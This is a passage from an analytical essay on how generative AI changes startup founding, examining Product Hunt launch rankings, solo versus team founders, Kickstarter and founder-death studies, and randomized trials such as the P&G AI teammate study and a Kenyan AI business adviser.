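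Cao and Bhatia (2025), in *How Founder Expertise Shapes the Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use a better comparison group on the same site, comparing product categories where generative AI is heavily used with categories where it isn't. Counting only the first launch from each web address, they found that launches rose 42% more in the heavy-use categories and that the median time to launch also fell more. Some founders in those categories were presumably selling AI rather than building with it. Cao and Bhatia also account for GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool that became generally available in June 2022, whereas Kim and colleagues count the five months after its release as part of the period before AI.

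### Launched once and left alone

The share of solo launches with an update on the site within a year fell from 4.9% before ChatGPT to 3.0% afterwards. That drop, in percentage points, was more than twice as large as the one among teams, and Kim and colleagues see it as a sign of short-lived, low-commitment entry. But solo launches roughly doubled, so if the later rate holds for all of them, the number with an update rose from about 2,100 to about 2,600.

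An update here means another post on Product Hunt, so a maker who improves an app every week without announcing it there counts as not having updated it. The site also discourages quick relaunches. In a question-and-answer session titled *I decide what's featured on the leaderboard*, Perez, who curates the daily list, told makers to wait six months before relaunching, though he had begun to allow exceptions for big updates. Among updated products, the first update comes after 9.6 months on average, so a 12-month limit must miss quite a few. Updating within 12 months is a crude measure of commitment, though equally crude for both periods.

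Solo products also became a little more unusual. Each launch carries tags such as "productivity" or "open source", and Kim and colleagues score a product by how few others that day have the same combination. The score rose for everyone, but more for solo makers, roughly as if 4% fewer products shared their tags. Different tags don't guarantee different ideas, since two AI note-taking apps can be tagged differently. Still, a busier site should make a unique combination harder to get, so even a small rise is interesting. The rise doesn't conflict with the evidence that language models make people's ideas more alike, because the score measures tags rather than ideas.

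### Who reaches the top ten

Teams' share of the daily top ten rose from 49.7% to 53.0% after ChatGPT's release, a gain that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. Their share of the top 30 rose from 38.1% to 39.5%, which could be chance, and their share of the top 50 fell slightly. Nearly all the gain in the top ten went to teams of four or more.

| Makers listed | Share of top ten before ChatGPT | Share after |
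|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.1% | 45.3% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 11.3% | 11.5% |
| 4 | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| More than 5 | 9.6% | 11.6% |

This table leaves out a few launches, probably ones with no maker listed, so teams' share is 51% and 55% instead of 50% and 53%.

Kim and colleagues don't report each group's chance of reaching the top ten, but their appendix has most of the figures needed to calculate it. Before ChatGPT, there were 42,201 solo launches and 11,064 team launches. Subtracting these from the total of 160,143 leaves about 107,000 launches afterwards, of which teams made between 16% and 19%. The lower figure comes from the growth in the ratio of solo to team launches, and the higher one from a two-point fall in teams' share that Kim and colleagues mention in their text.

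| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Solo launches | 42,201 | 87,000 to 90,000 |
| Team launches | 11,064 | 17,000 to 20,000 |
| Solo launches in the top ten | 3,171 | 3,036 |
| Team launches in the top ten | 3,290 | 3,667 |
| Solo chance of the top ten | 7.5% | about 3.5% |
| Team chance of the top ten | 30% | 18% to 21% |

Launches doubled while the number of places stayed at ten a day, so the average launch's chance of getting one halved. Solo makers posted at least 45,000 more launches than in the earlier period but won 135 fewer places.

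A team launch was about four times as likely as a solo one to reach the top ten before ChatGPT, and five or six times as likely afterwards. If the fourfold advantage had stayed the same, the increase in solo launches would have cut teams' share of the top ten from 51% to between 43% and 48%. Instead, it rose to 55%. The three-point gain that Kim and colleagues report therefore understates how far solo launches fell behind team launches in their chances of reaching the top ten.

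But part of teams' gain in the top ten may come from the top ten becoming a smaller share of all launches, because teams are more common near the top of the ranking. The top ten was the best 12% of launches in 2022, but less than 9% in 2023 and 2024 and about 4% in 2025. The best 12% in 2023 or 2024 would be the top fourteen or fifteen. Teams' share of that group must lie between their 53% of the top ten and their 39.5% of the top 30, so it may be no higher than the 50% they held before. On that measure, AI hasn't clearly strengthened teams.

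Rankings also can't show whether the best products got better. If AI had made every product twice as useful, the rankings would not have changed.

### Staff choose most of the top ten

The two-point fall in teams' share of all launches conflicts with the study's appendix, which shows a fifteen-point fall, from 34.2% to 19.1%. The 34.2% can't cover every launch before ChatGPT, because teams made only 20.8% of them. That row of the appendix includes only 22,405 of those 53,265 launches, or 23 a day, slightly fewer than staff were featuring.

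*Information Frictions in New Venture Finance* (Cao 2019) uses Product Hunt data from 2015 to 2018 and describes a daily ranking of featured products only, so the 34.2% is probably teams' share of featured launches. In October 2024 Product Hunt merged its lists into one, and the later figure seems to include thousands of launches that staff had chosen not to feature. The two-point fall is much closer to the truth, though the growth in the ratio of solo to team launches suggests a fall of four or five points.

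If this explanation is right, the same figures show where the teams' advantage came from. Before ChatGPT, team launches were about twice as likely as solo ones to be featured (about 69% compared with 35%) and, once featured, about twice as likely to reach the top ten (43% compared with 22%). During the period Cao studied, featuring depended mainly on early votes, though staff had the final say.

Staff have since become much choosier, featuring 42 launches a day in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. A forum post, Indie Hackers' *Is Product hunt dying?* (2024), dates the drop to 25 January 2024, although its percentages don't match the tracker's. With only 14 products featured a day in 2025, staff had settled most of the top ten before anybody voted. Featured products also start with a lead of 50 votes, according to Indie Hackers' *What it means not to be featured on Product hunt?*. Products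 that staff pass over can still get in, as one maker told Perez his had.

Crump writes in *Product Hunt Featuring Guidelines* that staff look for usefulness, novelty, craft and creativity, and don't feature templates, directories, courses or products that only have a waiting list. A page that collects email addresses for a waiting list is one of the cheapest tests a founder can run, but the rules keep it off the front page. If solo makers post most of these pages, as seems likely, stricter enforcement would push solo makers down the list even if voters' tastes had not changed. Perez wrote in early 2025 that staff had become stricter about the guidelines and that the bar keeps rising because AI has made apps so easy to build. Ayyangar, the site's chief executive, told makers to "expect our bar to rise, not lower".

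When Product Hunt's staff didn't feature a tool by the independent developer Nico Jeannen, he suggested that the site favoured startups with venture money because they could afford to buy ads. Indie Hackers reported wide support for him among other independent makers. The evidence for his theory is anecdotal, and Ayyangar replied that the tool wasn't interesting enough. But even if ads played no part, staff who preferred polished products could end up favouring larger teams.

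Not every change worked against solo makers. In spring 2023 the site began showing launches in random order for the first two hours of each day, later extended to four, so that products with supporters ready to vote at midnight couldn't lock in an early lead. According to Sprowl (2023), in *[ChangeLog] April 20, 2023 release notes*, this doubled the median number of votes a product received in the first two hours.

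In December 2024, Product Hunt started displaying points, which combine upvotes with comments, instead of upvotes alone. One maker replied to Ayyangar's *[ChangeLog] December 11* that a launch with over 800 upvotes now showed 193 points. The ranking had never followed raw upvotes exactly, so the change may have affected the displayed numbers more than the ranking.

Kim and colleagues don't adjust for any of these changes, and they compare only the average for the whole period before ChatGPT with the average for the whole period after. Splitting the later period at January 2024 would help. A gain for teams by the end of 2023, when staff were still featuring over a third of launches, would be much better evidence about AI than a gain that began when the featured list shrank.

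### Votes, and who counts as a maker

A team may also rank higher because its members know more people. If each maker can bring in 40 voters, a solo maker starts the day with 40 votes and a team of five starts with 200, even if their products are equally good. The site tries to discount bought votes and votes from fake accounts, but Perez says makers may share a launch with their own users as long as they don't reward them for voting. Teams had this advantage before ChatGPT, so it helps explain why they outrank solo makers more than why the gap grew.

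The makers on a launch page can also include designers and engineers who aren't founders. Cao explains that whoever posts a product may or may not tag its makers, who need an account on the site. A company with two founders and six employees could therefore appear as a team of eight, and three co-founders could appear as one person.

Cao left out public companies, companies more than five years old and those that had already raised later funding rounds. Kim and colleagues describe no such filter. Groups of more than five makers made the largest gains in the top ten, so some of the teams' gains may come from established companies that released AI products after 2022.

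### What a high rank is worth

Even a noisy ranking can affect whether a startup raises money. Cao looked at days when a startup's product dropped down the list for unrelated reasons, such as a release by Apple or Facebook that drew votes away. Losing one place cut the startup's chance of raising early venture money within six months by 0.23 percentage points, from an average of 2.43%. The loss was 0.37 points in the top half of the list and 0.09 in the bottom half. Cao can't tell whether investors respond to the rank itself, or whether a high rank brings customers and encourages the makers. If the effect still holds, weak launches that push a good product down a few places could hurt its chances of raising money.

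Cao and Bhatia found that AI had almost no effect, on average, on a venture's chance of raising venture capital. If launches rose by 42% and each had the same chance as before, the number of funded ventures would also rise by 42%. That would be a much better result for the newcomers than the top-ten figures suggest.

However, Cao and Bhatia adjust for the characteristics of each venture and its founders, so their result means that similar ventures were about as likely to get funding as before. It doesn't include any effect of a shift towards founders whom investors back less often. Because very few launches raise venture money, the estimate could also miss a fairly large change in either direction.

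## Whether teams do better than solo founders, and why

After ChatGPT's release, team launches on Product Hunt were five or six times as likely as solo ones to reach the daily top ten. Part of that gap may come from the site's rules, and part from who forms a team, since a founder with a strong idea and a good reputation can more easily recruit a partner. If those were the only reasons, finding a co-founder would not help Ines.

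### What a co-founder adds

Co-founders write code, work on strategy, chase sales leads, pitch to investors and share the emotional strain, according to *Solo vs. Co* (Travis Howell and Bingham, 2019). (A different Howell studied startup competitions.) Ines knows bakeries but can't write software, so a partner who can would save her from hiring somebody. The partner would also roughly double the hours that go into the business and bring a second set of contacts. Language models now supply some of the missing skills and any number of hours, but not contacts with café owners.

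A partner also provides a second judgement on which test results to believe. In the earlier example, a founder with a strong idea gained $440,000 on average by building only after it passed a test that is right 80% of the time. Suppose the test is a set of customer interviews, and a partner reads them as accurately as the founder but makes independent mistakes. If they build only when both agree the idea is good, they build 64% of good ideas instead of 80%, but only 4% of bad ones instead of 20%, and the average gain rises to $568,000. If they always made the same judgement, they would do no better than the founder alone. Even with independent mistakes, an equal split gives each partner $284,000, which is less than the founder would have made alone.

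Teams could also do better because investors prefer them, even if teams are no better at running a company. *Sole Survivors* (Greenberg and Mollick, 2020) recounts that Paul Graham of the accelerator Y Combinator put having a single founder at the top of a 2006 list of mistakes that kill startups, and that the accelerator Techstars told solo applicants to look for co-founders. Carta guesses, according to Funds Society (2025), that investors want a mix of commercial and technical skills, and protection in case the lead founder leaves. A solo founder may therefore raise less money and grow more slowly as a result.

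### What a co-founder costs

In Carta's data, solo founders own about 28% of their company when it is sold or goes public, while the lead founder of a team owns about 16% (Walker 2025, *VCs Don't Like Solo Founders but Should They*). A lead founder with partners therefore needs a company worth about 75% more to end up as rich. Co-founders mostly split the founders' share, so adding them has little effect on the investors' share. An investor can therefore reasonably prefer a team even when the founder would be better off working alone.

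Partners also fall out. Roughly a quarter of two-founder teams lose a founder by year four, according to another summary of Carta's data, CED's *What Seed Looks Like Now* (2026). Partners also have to agree before they act. Ines switched from households to cafés as soon as the first orders faded. A partner who had built the household service might have argued for keeping it another month, which would have been a waste if Ines was right and a useful check if she was wrong.

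### Solo founders on Kickstarter

*Sole Survivors* is the best-known evidence that these drawbacks can outweigh the benefits. Greenberg and Mollick surveyed people who had raised money between 2009 and May 2015 on Kickstarter, a website where backers pay for projects in advance. About 12% completed the survey. They kept the 3,526 ventures whose founders had set up a formal organisation, such as a company, partnership or non-profit.

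The percentages below convert the study's statistical estimates into ordinary shares, before any adjustment for industry, funding or experience.

| Founders | Share of sample | Running as a business | Running as a non-profit or artistic project | Not operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 28% | 66% | 24% | 8% |
| Two | 31% | 47% | 33% | 18% |
| Three or more | 41% | 46% | 36% | 17% |

Solo ventures were about half as likely as those started by teams to have stopped, and adjusting for the founders' experience, industry and funding hardly changed this. Solo founders were also about 1.4 times as likely as teams of three or more to have an ongoing business (66% against 46%). This gap is usually described as larger. Greenberg and Mollick write that solo founders were 2.3 times more likely to have one, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The MIT Sloan article *2 founders are not always better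 than 1* (Somers) says they were twice as likely to succeed. Much of the difference arises because teams more often ran non-profits and arts projects, which aren't failures.

Solo founders also had at least as much revenue as teams. On a 12-step scale of yearly revenue, from nothing to over $10 million, they averaged 0.19 steps higher than pairs and 0.11 steps higher than larger teams, though the second difference could be due to chance.

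Survival is easier for a solo founder, though, because the venture has to support only one person. The competition study, by contrast, counted a founder who carried on alone as having given up. The Kickstarter sample also includes only founders who had already raised money there, so it leaves out solo founders who couldn't do that without help. Greenberg and Mollick call their research descriptive because founders choose whether to have partners.

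The study provides very little evidence about the most successful ventures. Together, the ventures had brought in about $358 million, an average of roughly $100,000 each, and only about 1% had merged or been bought. The study also measured revenue on a 12-step scale, which doesn't show how far ahead the largest venture was.

Howell and Bingham studied startups from Y Combinator and Crunchbase, which are much closer to the companies investors fund, and found that solo founders did worse than teams. Solo founders with broad or deep experience made up part of the gap. Both results may be right, because a designer selling a board game through Kickstarter probably gains less from a partner than somebody trying to build a software company quickly with investors' money.

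### When a founder dies

When a founder dies unexpectedly, the cause usually has nothing to do with how the company is doing. Researchers can therefore compare companies that lost a founder with similar companies that didn't, which removes much of the selection bias.

Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023), in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, found about 25,000 American startups where a member of the first-year team had died at 60 or younger within the company's first six years. They matched each to a startup of the same age, industry, state and legal form, with a team of similar size and age. They defined founders as the owner and the best-paid people present from the first day, up to three per company. Companies that lost a founder were about 26% more likely than their matches to close within a year.

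Losing any other first-year employee barely affected survival, but it cut employment and revenue by about 6%, and the companies had not recovered ten years later. The harm from losing someone hired in the second year faded within two or three years. So the earliest employees seem to matter even if they aren't called founders, and a solo founder with two good early employees may have most of the advantages of a founding team.

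Becker and Hvide's *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2015) studied Norwegian companies where one person had started out owning more than half the shares. When that person died, the company's chance of surviving dropped by about 25%, and its sales had still not recovered four or five years later. The death of a chief executive who hadn't founded the company did much less damage, so the upheaval of changing leaders doesn't fully explain the harm. The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance*, covers nearly 1,500 deaths and estimates that larger startups lost about 60% of their sales on average.

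Founders also bring access to money. Medeiros Junior and Van Doornik (2021) found that Brazilian companies got less bank credit, paid higher interest and defaulted more often after a founder's unexpected death, mainly when the founder was also a manager.

These studies show how much a company depends on a founder it grew up around, not how much a solo founder would gain by adding one. A company that two people built will have divided its work between them, so it suffers when half of that work stops, whereas a company that one person built never depended on a second. The Norwegian results support both sides of the argument, because a majority owner who accounts for so much of a company's sales shows that one person can evidently do a great deal, but also that the company is in serious trouble without that person. Companies where a relative was a co-owner from the start seemed to cope better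 with the owner's death, although they were fewer than 6% of the sample.

Few owners die while running their businesses. In the 2015 version, 205 of 16,127 majority owners died over about a decade, so protection against a death isn't much of a reason to find a partner. Founders leave far more often for other reasons, and only teams can lose a co-founder. One in four pairs break up, which would be a major drawback of starting as a pair if a departure did nearly as much harm as a death. It probably does less harm on average, since some of those who leave were contributing little.

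### Pairs and individuals at Procter & Gamble

Randomly giving some founders a partner would settle the question, but few founders would agree to it. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2025) reports the next best test, an experiment with 791 employees of Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company. In one-day online workshops between May and July 2024, the employees worked on real product problems from their own part of the business. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, and with or without an AI tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side. Expert judges scored each solution from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced it.

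The table gives average quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI. The counts are each group's share multiplied by its size.

| Who worked on the problem | Solutions | Average quality | Share in the top 10% | Number in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 154 | 0 | 5.8% | 9 |
| Two people | 115 | +0.24 | 9.5% | 11 |
| One person with AI | 155 | +0.37 | 7.7% | 12 |
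| Two people with AI | 126 | +0.39 | 15.0% | 19 |

On average, one person with AI did at least as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI were hardly better on average than individuals with AI, but they produced nearly twice the share of top solutions. Teams seem to have a similar lead at the top of Product Hunt.

The result at the top is fragile because it rests on 19 solutions against 12. Chance alone would produce a gap that large between pairs and individuals with AI about 6% of the time, and the gap between pairs with and without AI about 19% of the time. Only the comparison with people who had neither a partner nor AI is clear.

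A pair also takes two people. Two employees working separately with AI would have had a 14.8% chance that at least one of them produced a top solution, almost the same as the 15.0% for a pair. So a company or an economy that wants the most top solutions from a given number of people does about as well without pairing them. A founder has more reason to want a partner, because she has only one venture and a pair's chance of a top solution is about twice hers.

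The experiment also looked at judgement by having everyone write down five ideas and then pick one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% in the groups that used AI. A random pick would be right 20% of the time. The AI groups still ended up with better ideas, because their five were better to begin with. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may agree with people too readily, whereas a human partner objects. If so, a human partner would be most useful for deciding which test results to believe.

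AI replaced a partner's knowledge more easily than a partner's judgement. Among employees who seldom worked on new products, a human partner raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, while AI raised it by 0.32. Researchers tended to propose technical ideas and commercial staff commercial ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI.

Other experiments had partly similar results. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (2024), individuals with ChatGPT matched teams without it but did worse than teams with it. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), teams with AI were no better than human-only teams at checking whether published social science holds up. Checking research is more like deciding whether a test result is real than brainstorming is, so this is another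 reason to think AI helps founders more with producing ideas than with judging them. However, models have improved a lot since GPT-4 and may now be better judges.

Experiments like these also remove one of the main risks of having a partner, which is that the partner may not turn up. Dell'Acqua and colleagues connected pairs only once both people were present, and gave anyone whose partner was missing a solo task. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), which compared people working with an AI agent to people working in human pairs, excluded 83 of its human pairs, or 14%, because someone dropped out. That is reasonable for studying how pairs work, but a founder whose partner quits has to deal with the loss. The Procter & Gamble pairs also had little to argue about, since they worked together for only a day and owned none of the result.

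### A small company is not a solo founder

Startups built around AI had 25% fewer employees than others of the same industry and age, according to *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026), which covers Y Combinator startups and other American startups that first raised venture money between 2020 and 2024. Valuations were similar, so value per employee was about a third higher. Engineers made up a larger share of the staff, while the shares of entry-level workers and managers were each about 15% smaller.

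Kim and Koning's main explanation is that these companies build AI into the product they sell, which is different from giving staff AI tools to work faster. A company that sells automated bookkeeping, for example, needs fewer bookkeepers for each customer. Similar valuations don't mean similar profits, because investors have been very keen on AI and computing costs offset some of the savings on wages. Small startups can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars a month on AI, according to *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams* (Nolan, 2026).

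This evidence doesn't show how many founders a company should have. A startup that would have employed twelve people and now employs nine may have one founder or four. Companies with few staff and huge valuations also existed before ChatGPT. Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook agreed to buy it for roughly $1 billion in 2012.

Solo founders don't necessarily stay alone. Using Carta's data, Walker and Shad (2025) found in *Solo Founders Report 2025* that solo founders hire their first employee after a median of 399 days, compared with 480 for teams. Some of them seem to replace a co-founder with an employee, who receives far fewer shares. Early employees matter enough that losing one does lasting harm, so comparing solo founders with teams may often mean comparing two kinds of team.

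### What solo companies raise and earn

Solo founders raise venture money much less often. They started 35% of the new companies on Carta in 2024 but only 17% of those that also closed a venture round that year, Funds Society reported. That gives a solo company about two-fifths of a team's chance, or nearly half if Carta's later and lower estimates of the solo share are right. In 2025 companies with two founders were 36% of new startups and closed 36% of rounds, while solo founders were another 36% and closed 20%, according to Carta's *Dynamic duos* (2026). (Some of those rounds went to companies from earlier years, when solo founders were rarer, so the 2025 figures exaggerate the gap.)

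Among companies that reach a Series A, usually the first large venture round, the difference disappears. Solo Founders (2026), an organisation that promotes solo founders, gives valuations of $54.9 million for solo companies and $53.6 million for teams, also from Carta. If investors held solo founders to a higher standard, they would fund only the best of them, and those founders' companies should then be worth more than the average team's. The similar valuations are weak evidence that investors don't do this, though investors biased against solo founders would also value their companies too low.

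Revenue is a better measure because investors don't decide it. Stripe, a payments company, has an interest in encouraging founders because its Atlas service registers new companies. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that among solo companies on Atlas, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2024, while revenue at the 90th percentile was 19% higher. It was 61 times the median, up from 34 times four years ago. The 2025 changes imply a ratio of about 39 in 2024, so most of the increase happened in one year.

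An increase in weak newcomers can't be the whole explanation, because adding weak companies lowers the 90th percentile as well as the median. Either the strongest solo founders earned more than before, or more strong founders decided to work alone. Cheap testing could cause the first by widening the spread of outcomes, while the second would leave the overall results of startups unchanged.

Carey also compared solo companies with teams. Solo companies earned more at first, but after two years the 90th-percentile team had 53% more revenue than the 90th-percentile solo company, even after allowing for investors' money. Since a team has at least two founders, that is less revenue per founder. A lead founder needs the company to be worth 75% more to make up for the smaller stake, so a solo founder may still end up richer, though revenue is only a rough guide to value.

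Among companies that had taken no outside money, teams were only 5% ahead at the 99th percentile. This comparison favors solo founders, because investors fund teams more often and so remove more of the best teams from it. The companies also date from 2022 and 2023, before AI coding agents were common, so the gap may have changed since.

No one seems to have counted how many one-person companies have sold for large sums, or how many tried. Nolan describes one founder, Maor Shlomo, who built Base44, a tool that makes software from a description, in four months without a co-founder. It launched in February 2025, earned nearly $1.5 million within a month and sold to the website company Wix in June for $80 million. Shlomo had already spent seven years building a company of more than 100 people, so he is an example of an experienced founder who can do without a partner. He wrote AI agents to sort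 users' feedback and test the product, but switched off his customer support bot after two weeks because he needed to read the complaints himself. At night he set an alarm every two or three hours to check that the servers were running. He sold partly because reaching a global market took consumer marketing skills that he didn't have and Wix did.

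## Which ventures gain from using AI

How AI affects an existing venture depends partly on choices like Shlomo's decision to switch off his support bot. AI might therefore help most the founders who already choose well, which would widen the spread of outcomes, but it might instead help the weakest catch up. In studies of single tasks, less skilled people have often gained the most, as the least creative writers did in Doshi and Hauser's story experiment. Those results may not carry over to founders, who have many tasks, because someone has to decide which of them AI should do.

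### The same tools, different workshops

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 515 startups in an online accelerator at INSEAD, a business school. A little over half of the startups already had customers and about a third had revenue, according to a summary of the paper, *ai adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*. Every startup received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as Google and OpenAI, and a three-hour technical class each week.

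The two groups differed only in what they studied in a weekly one-hour workshop. The 260 startups in the control group studied general entrepreneurship, such as how to describe a target customer. The other 255 studied companies that had reorganized their work around AI, such as Gamma, where one product manager released new features without an engineering team, and FazeShift, which automated all eight steps of collecting customers' payments.

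Kim, Kim and Koning call the difficulty of finding such uses of AI the mapping problem. Suppose a founder spends 20 days building each version of a product and 10 days collecting customers' reactions. If AI cuts the building to 2 days, she can test one version every 12 days instead of every 30. If she also has AI build three versions at once and shows customers all three, she tests an average of one every 4 days. The second improvement doesn't require better AI, but she has to notice that collecting reactions now takes most of the time.

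The table shows how the startups in the AI workshops had done by the end of the ten-week programme, compared with the control group.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI found | +2.7 (44%) |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Had launched a product | +4.7 points |
| Had paying customers | +11 points (18%) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside money wanted | −$220,000 (39.5%) |
| Demand for staff | no change |

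An 11-point gain that is also an 18% gain implies that about 61% of the control group had paying customers, compared with 72% of the others. The extra tasks were things founders could do by themselves, such as building the product, designing web pages and making financial models. They didn't interview more customers or pitch to more investors. One startup used AI to sort, check and price bids without hiring technical staff, and went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*

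Both groups had AI, so the trial measures the value of being shown where to use it, not the value of AI itself. Kim, Kim and Koning also estimate that each extra use raised revenue by 26%. Compounded over 2.7 uses, that comes to about 1.9 times, which is the same result in another form. The estimate also assumes that the workshops raised revenue only by increasing the number of AI uses, but an hour a week on how successful companies work could easily teach a founder about pricing or business models too.

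The drop in how much money founders wanted has a similar problem. It measures how much they expected to raise, and one of the workshop cases was the software-testing company Ranger, which had put off raising venture capital. Founders who heard about Ranger may have given lower figures partly because its example made raising less look sensible. Their answers do fit the smaller first rounds that investors exposed to AI have made since ChatGPT was released.

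Kim, Kim and Koning (2025), in *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, publicly registered their planned measures before the results came in. The main outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the venture was still operating six months after the programme. Revenue was a secondary outcome. The programme began in September 2025 and the paper is dated March 2026, which was too early to measure survival at six months. The revenue figure is therefore a ten-week result, reported by the founders themselves.

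The registration also lists 585 startups, 70 more than the paper. The summary gives a dropout rate of only 1.6%, which presumably excludes startups that enrolled but hardly took part. If those startups left before the workshops began to differ between groups, the comparison is still fair.

In *The Mapping Problem*, the blogger thinkingaides points out that the paper doesn't measure the quality of the startups' work. One startup replaced its part-time designer with AI, and another used an AI agent to plan clinical trials. Either change could look like progress for ten weeks and go badly wrong later.

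### What a gain at the 90th percentile means

Gains in revenue and investment were largest at the 90th percentile and above. Kim, Kim and Koning interpret this as a sign that AI raises the upper range of what startups achieve more than it helps weak startups.

To estimate an effect at a percentile, researchers sort each group by revenue and compare the startups at the same rank. In groups of about 255, the 90th percentile is roughly the 26th startup from the top, and the 95th is roughly the 13th. These estimates therefore depend on a few dozen companies at most.

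They also compare earnings ranks, not individual companies. Suppose we could see what each of five startups would earn with and without the workshops. With only five, the top earner represents the 90th percentile.

| Startup | Without the workshops | With them, same order | With them, new order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $0 | $90,000 |
| B | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| C | $5,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |
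| D | $10,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| E | $40,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 |
| Average | $11,200 | $21,200 | $21,200 |

The last two columns contain the same five results, so both show a gain of $50,000 at the top and no effect at the other percentiles. Average revenue is 1.9 times as high in both. If the startups kept the same order, the workshops made the strongest one stronger and left the others alone. If the order changed as in the last column, the workshops turned the weakest startup into the strongest and made the other four worse off. In a real trial each startup is in only one group, so nobody can see which happened.

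The dollar gains could be largest among the top startups even if the workshops raised every startup's revenue by the same proportion. If they had multiplied revenue by 1.9, a startup with $1,000 would have gained $900 and one with $40,000 would have gained $36,000. Startups with no revenue would have gained nothing, and there seem to have been many of these. Thinkingaides reads one of the paper's charts as showing that 48.1% of the control group and 46.6% of the other startups had any revenue. These figures are probably from the end of the programme, because only about a third of startups had revenue at the start. If so, the workshops raised how much startups earned without raising the share that earned anything, which is a bit hard to reconcile with the 11-point rise in paying customers.

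The post reports that startups with more traction before the trial gained no more than the others, and neither did those with technical founders. On the yes-or-no measure of whether a startup had won customers, those that started with none gained 19.6 points more than those that started with some. Since 55% of the startups already had customers, the average gain of 11 points works out at about 22 points for those without and 2 points for those with. Much of that difference is automatic, because a startup that already has customers can't improve on this measure.

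This is fairly weak evidence that head starts don't matter. The traction score in the registration counts whether a startup has revenue, has raised money and has launched a product, so $100 of revenue counts the same as $100,000. A sample of 515 is also much better for detecting an average effect than a difference in effects between subgroups. Still, the evidence counts against the simplest interpretation, that AI made the strongest startups stronger.

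### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The clearest evidence that stronger businesses gain more from AI comes from a study of much smaller companies. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 business owners in Kenya through Facebook ads. They ran businesses such as food stalls, clothes shops and poultry farms, with an average monthly profit of about $120. The typical owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year.

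The researchers gave 322 owners, chosen at random, an adviser built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. It answered each question with three to five suggestions, and the owner could type a number to get more detail on one of them. The other 318 owners received links to standard business guides, which almost nobody used. The researchers sent the guides so that both groups got some help. Otherwise, owners with the adviser might have done better, or reported better results, just because they were getting attention.

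Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners on revenue and profit three times before introducing the adviser and four times afterwards, the last in autumn 2023. About 97% completed every survey. The researchers combined the answers into one index of performance and, as planned in advance, compared owners who were above the median before the trial with those below it. The table shows the results from the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*. The last column comes from the paper's appendix and is adjusted for the number of comparisons.

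| Owners | Effect of the adviser | How often chance alone would produce this |
|---|---|---|
| All | no clear effect | 32% |
| Weaker half | nearly −10% | 2% |
| Stronger half | over +15% | 9% |

The 2024 draft estimated an average effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so a modest average gain is still possible. The draft also reported that stronger owners gained, whereas the published version says only that they may have benefited. The harm to weaker owners is now more certain than the gain to stronger ones, although people usually describe the trial as showing that AI helps stronger owners.

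The adviser also seems to have widened the spread of revenue among owners. Before the trial, the standard deviation of monthly revenue was about 7% higher among the owners who would get the adviser than among the others, and afterwards it was 32% higher. For weekly revenue, the gap rose only from 1% to 8%, so a few owners with very good months may account for much of the widening.

Weaker and stronger owners asked the adviser similar questions and got similar answers, but they used different suggestions. In the control group, 41% of weaker owners mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, compared with about 53% of weaker owners with the adviser. Stronger owners made more specific changes, such as finding another source of power for blackouts. HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most* describes one who added gaming accessories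 to a cybercafe. Among owners with the adviser, about 11% of the stronger ones and about 2% of the weaker ones mentioned it when describing their changes.

Otis and colleagues conclude that the weaker owners picked generic advice that didn't suit them. But their appendix shows that 55% of stronger owners without the adviser also mentioned discounts or advertising, so the adviser only brought weaker owners up to the rate of the stronger ones. Discounts can't be bad for everyone, but they may be worse for a business with thin margins. If a shop pays 80 shillings for something it sells at 100, it has to sell twice as many after a 10% discount to make the same profit. If it pays 50 shillings, it has to sell only a quarter more. Nobody tested this in the trial, but it would explain how the same advice could help one owner and hurt another.

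The trial used a 2023 model whose only information about each business was what the owner typed into WhatsApp. A newer model that prompted owners to enter their costs before it suggested a discount might do the weaker owners less harm.

### Products that AI can only partly build

Cao and Bhatia ask a similar question about software founders in *Vibecoding and Digital Entrepreneurship*, a May 2026 rewrite of their Product Hunt study. Vibecoding means getting AI to write software without fully checking the code. The new version covers 45,226 ventures that first launched between 2021 and 2024, and its results differ considerably from those of the earlier version.

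Cao and Bhatia sorted the products into 310 groups by their descriptions, then had a language model rate how much of the work of building each group's products AI could do. AI could do nearly all of the work for some products and part of it for others, which still needed people who know about areas such as security, hardware or medical rules. Products that AI could hardly help build served as the comparison group.

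| | AI can build nearly all of it | AI can build part of it |
|---|---|---|
| First launches | +15% | +19% |
| First launches that still had visitors a year later | +5% (could be chance) | +11% |
| The same, with a technical founder | no clear change | +11% |
| The same, without a technical founder | no clear change | about zero |

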